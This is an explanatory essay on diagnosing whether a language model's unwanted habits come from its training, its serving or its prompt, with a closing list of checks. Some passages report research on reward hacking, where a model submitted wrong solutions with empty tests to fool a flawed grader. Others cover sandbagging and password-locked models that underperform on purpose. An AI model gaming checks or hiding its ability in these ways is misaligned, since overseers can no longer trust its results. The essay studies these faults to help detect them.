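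Sending the same context to the same model on another platform is a much more informative test. Suppose the fault appears there too, and the probability of this is 0.05 if the cause is a serving fault and 0.95 if it is either of the other two causes.

| Cause | At first | After one failed prompt | After the fault also appears elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | 33% | 58% | 7% |
| Learned habit | 33% | 36% | 80% |
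| Bad context | 33% | 6% | 13% |

The probability that a corrective prompt fails when the cause is bad context is the easiest number to get wrong. The value used here suits a joke that the user can tell the model to drop, but not a hidden developer instruction, which a model may put ahead of the user's request. If the probability for a hidden instruction were 0.8, then after a failed prompt the chances would be 40% for a serving fault, 34% for bad context and 26% for a learned habit, so the failure would be slight evidence against a training explanation.

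### Prompts against habits that researchers trained in

Estimating how often prompts fail to correct learned habits requires habits that are known to be learned. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) created such habits by training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a grader with a known flaw. The grader accepted a test function written by the model if it ran without an error, so an empty test earned the same reward as a correct solution.

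Before training, the model never used this trick. Afterwards, it submitted a wrong solution with a fake test in 49.8% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 41.8% with no system prompt. Under a prompt that forbade such tricks, the rate was 53.6%. Results varied by six to nine percentage points between runs, so the ban may not have raised the rate, but there is no sign that it helped.

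Changing the training did help. Zhao and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour when there was no system prompt. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts they tested, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. For this habit, the five-step argument would have led to the right answer.

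Another habit was easier to correct by prompt. The team fine-tuned the same base model to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. With a system prompt to refuse such requests, the rate fell to 26.2%. One clear instruction therefore removed about three-quarters of one learned habit and none of another, so no single number like 0.6 can describe them all. The prompt may have worked here because the original model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and the prompt could bring that behaviour back.

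In the reverse test, the researchers gave the original model a malicious system prompt, and it accepted 76.1% of the harmful requests. Someone who saw only those answers could easily have attributed the behavior to the model's weights, although the prompt caused it.

### Telling a model not to mention something

Many corrections take the form "don't mention X", which is a harder test than it seems because the prompt has to name X. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such bans fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used 2,500 questions with one natural answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model to answer in one word without using that answer. It drew 16 answers per question. If P₀ is the probability of the forbidden word without the ban, the fitted chance of a violation is

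P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P₀))

This rises from about 5% when P₀ is near 0 to 45% when it is near 1, although individual questions vary widely around the curve.

The banned word was usually the right answer to the question. A model that says "Paris" after being told not to has failed to follow an instruction, but it hasn't learned anything wrong about France. That failure can also be a shortcoming of training, but it is different from a bad habit, and the five-step argument doesn't separate the two. If a model keeps using "tapestry" after being told not to, training may have made the word too common, taught the model too little about obeying bans, or both.

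Rana also tested whether naming the forbidden word backfires. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the questions where the model's most probable answer broke the ban, and in 13% of those where the model complied. In most failures, therefore, the ban lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why some bans fail. Evidence from failed prompts needs the same check, because a result that is equally likely under two causes doesn't help to choose between them.

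Backfiring seems to be common in older and smaller models. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. Their baseline was the forbidden word's probability after the longest stretches of text. In most of the models the word became more probable than that baseline, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. But any recently named word might exceed this baseline, whether or not the prompt banned it. A prompt that mentioned X neutrally would have been a better control.

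Banning a concept in the prompt works much better when the model has other good things to write. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe things such as an arctic environment. The target concept, such as a white bear, appeared by name in 10% of the texts when the prompt gave no instruction about it, and in none when the prompt banned it. An arctic scene doesn't need a bear, whereas a question about France's capital has only one good answer.

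A simple classifier could still detect the banned concept in the model's internal state, even when the prompt had described the concept without naming it. The finished texts were also slightly closer in meaning to the concept than texts written without any instruction. The classifier result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model has to represent an instruction to follow it. Still, an output that avoids the concept is poor evidence of what is happening inside the model.

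*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested four models that use a lot of em dashes. When explicitly told not to use them, GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 produced 1.57. The paper attributes the difference to how deeply preference training embedded the habit, but the counts alone can't show whether a model has a strong habit or is bad at following instructions. ChatGPT used to ignore such bans too. In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that it would now follow them in users' custom instructions, as Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports. If ChatGPT still used em dashes freely when nobody objected, OpenAI had made it better at following the instruction without removing the habit.

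### The goblin ban in Codex

The best-known ban of this kind is in the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ban, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons, four other named creatures and animals in general unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report cited in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) reports that the instructions for earlier models in the same file don't contain the ban.

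The ban showed that somebody at OpenAI had noticed the goblins, but it didn't show where they came from. The outside test that seldom produced a goblin was an attempt to find out, and was posted on the forum LessWrong. Its author asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, four questions ten times each, first with no system prompt and then with the Codex instructions. The table shows the results for the three newest models.

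| Answers out of 10, without → with the Codex instructions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names "goblin" as a creature starting with G | 5 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Names "goblin" as a favourite word starting with G and ending in N | 8 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Mentions goblins as a topic for a chat about fantasy | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Calls goblins good rather than bad | 0 → 1 | 2 → 10 | 0 → 10 |

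Most of these differences are weak evidence. With the instructions, GPT-5.4 named goblins in three more answers to one question and three fewer answers to another. If three goblins were placed at random among 20 answers, all three would fall in the same group of ten 21% of the time. The drop from eight to none in GPT-5.2 is too large for chance, but the ban was only a small part of the added instructions, so other parts may have caused the drop. The same caution applies to the odd last row, where GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 called goblins good every time they had the instructions that banned them.

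The test couldn't show whether the ban worked on GPT-5.5, the model it was written for, because GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins even without the instructions. Ten answers per question are also far too few to detect a rare habit. If one ordinary answer in 200 mentioned a goblin (an invented rate), it would take about 600 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The questions were also poorly suited to finding the habit, because OpenAI's staff had noticed goblins in metaphors, and a model that calls a software bug a goblin may still answer "giraffe" when asked for an animal.

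The author took the results as evidence against the theory that preference training had caused the goblins, and as slight evidence for a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. The author also called the study surface-level. Shortly afterwards, on 29 April, OpenAI published its explanation, which traced the habit to a reward used in training. The author was partly right about personas, since OpenAI found that the Nerdy prompt made the creatures much more common, but was wrong to treat the two explanations as rivals. Training can store a habit that appears mostly in certain contexts, so a test outside those contexts will miss it.

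TidBITS described the opposite experience. During a long conversation about a presentation, ChatGPT wrote phrases such as "the spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin", and the article presents this as evidence that the habit outlasted OpenAI's fixes. But the ban was in Codex's instructions, and the article gives no evidence that ChatGPT had a similar one. The writer added "don't mention goblins" to the custom instructions only afterwards and didn't report whether it worked. So the article shows that the habit persisted in ChatGPT, but it may not be evidence of whether the Codex ban works. Its eight examples also aren't independent, because each mention became part of the context for the next, and one refers back to an earlier goblin.

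The ban would be easy to test. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with every line containing "goblins" removed from GPT-5.5's instructions. A tester could give Codex the same few hundred coding tasks with and without those lines and count the mentions of creatures. The command would also remove any other rules on those lines, so the tester should check for them. OpenAI's account includes no such counts. They would measure how well the ban works, but they couldn't show that the habit was gone from the model's weights, because goblins that disappeared with the ban might return without it.

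### When the prompt works

A model can still have a training fault when a prompt corrects its output. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one prompt cut acceptance of harmful requests from 100% to 26.2% without changing the model's weights. In another test, the team trained a model to mention goblins under a system prompt that cast it as a playful mentor. Mentions were then about 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others, on average. A user who switched to a different persona would see most of the mentions disappear and might reasonably think the old prompt had been the whole problem.

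A prompt can also fix one thing by damaging another. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, a quirk that Anthropic says also makes it smarter on hard problems. Anthropic released the model on 16 April 2026 with a new instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command) and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality.

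In response to users' complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic tested the system prompt again with a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April and concluded that it had hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

Anthropic didn't report how much shorter the answers became. Even if every answer had met the limit, the model's tendency to write at length would have remained in its weights, and the code would still have been worse. A tester who counted only words would have called the correction a success. The drop in quality is also an example of the opposite error, mistaking a fault in the prompt for a fault in training. Users saw the model get worse at programming, but they couldn't see the instruction that caused this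 or delete it with their own prompts. Anthropic could remove it in a day without retraining.

### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

When prompts fail, a researcher with access to the weights can try a little further training. The clearest cases come from research on *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability. Researchers can create a *password-locked* model by training it to answer correctly when the prompt contains a secret string and badly otherwise. Nobody would find the string by rewording the question. A random password of ten lower-case letters, for example, would have about 140 trillion possibilities.

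*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several ways of recovering the hidden ability. Its prompting methods include giving the model five worked examples and writing the start of its answer. The paper describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely used method, and a strong one because it can recover a hidden ability from a small number of correct demonstrations. The study set aside 400 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for training and tuning its methods. If a model's score on the remaining questions jumps after training on a few hundred, the model probably knew the answers already, because learning the answers to some questions doesn't teach it unrelated facts.

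That reasoning is much weaker for style or variety. Fine-tuning on a few hundred varied stories might reveal a range the model already had, or it might teach a new one, since the variety of fine-tuning data affects the variety of the output. The researcher needs a comparison, such as training a similar model, known to lack the range, on the same stories. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught the range, but if the first improves after 50 examples and the second needs 5,000, the first probably had it already.

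Soft prompts are tuned vectors rather than typed text. They are a middle course between hand-written prompts and retraining because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, points out that a hand-written prompt can prove that an ability exists, but its failure doesn't prove the ability is missing. Nordby recommends soft prompts because gradient descent can use the model's internal workings directly, and argues that they can expose any hidden ability in a model that can be trained this way. That is too strong as a general rule, since tuned prompts failed to reach some targets in the coin experiments. A soft prompt's success can also be misleading, because a powerful enough one can carry the answer in its own vectors.

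Training can still be at fault when a missing ability is recovered. The weights of a password-locked model can produce the correct answers, so step 3 of the argument is wrong if it means that they can't. But training stopped the model from giving those answers without the password. Earlier training may likewise have suppressed variety in an ordinary assistant that writes varied stories only after a little fine-tuning.

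### Checks to run, in order

The easiest checks come first, and they also rule out causes unrelated to training. Each check should use the same model version and sampling settings as the original failure, unless it is meant to change them.

1. Repeat the exact request at least 20 times in new conversations. If the fault disappears, earlier messages probably contributed to it. Even then, no faults in 20 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.
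2. Send the request through the API without the app's instructions, then try another platform or trusted software. If the fault disappears at either step, there is no case yet against the weights.
3. Replace the ban with a request for what is wanted, and add a few examples. Success shows that the weights can produce the right output, but not that their default behaviour is sound.
4. If the request still fails, try an equally difficult one on another subject. If both fail, the model may be bad at following this kind of instruction. If only the original fails, a learned habit becomes the leading explanation.
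5. Ask whether one prompt could reach the target at all. For a mixture, let a program choose at random between two prompts. If that works, the failure came from asking one prompt to do both jobs.
6. Fine-tune the model on a small number of examples, alongside a comparison model that lacks the ability. Much faster improvement in the first model suggests that the ability was already there. If neither improves, the test may simply have been too small.
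7. Compare checkpoints from before and after the suspected stage of training, then repeat that stage without the suspected reward or data. If the fault first appears at that stage and doesn't appear in the repeat, the developer can name the cause.

A user of a closed model can usually complete the first five checks, except for the part of the second that requires trusted software. Together, these checks can justify concluding that a fault is probably in the weights. Attributing the fault to a particular reward or set of training examples requires the seventh check, which only the developer can run on a closed model.
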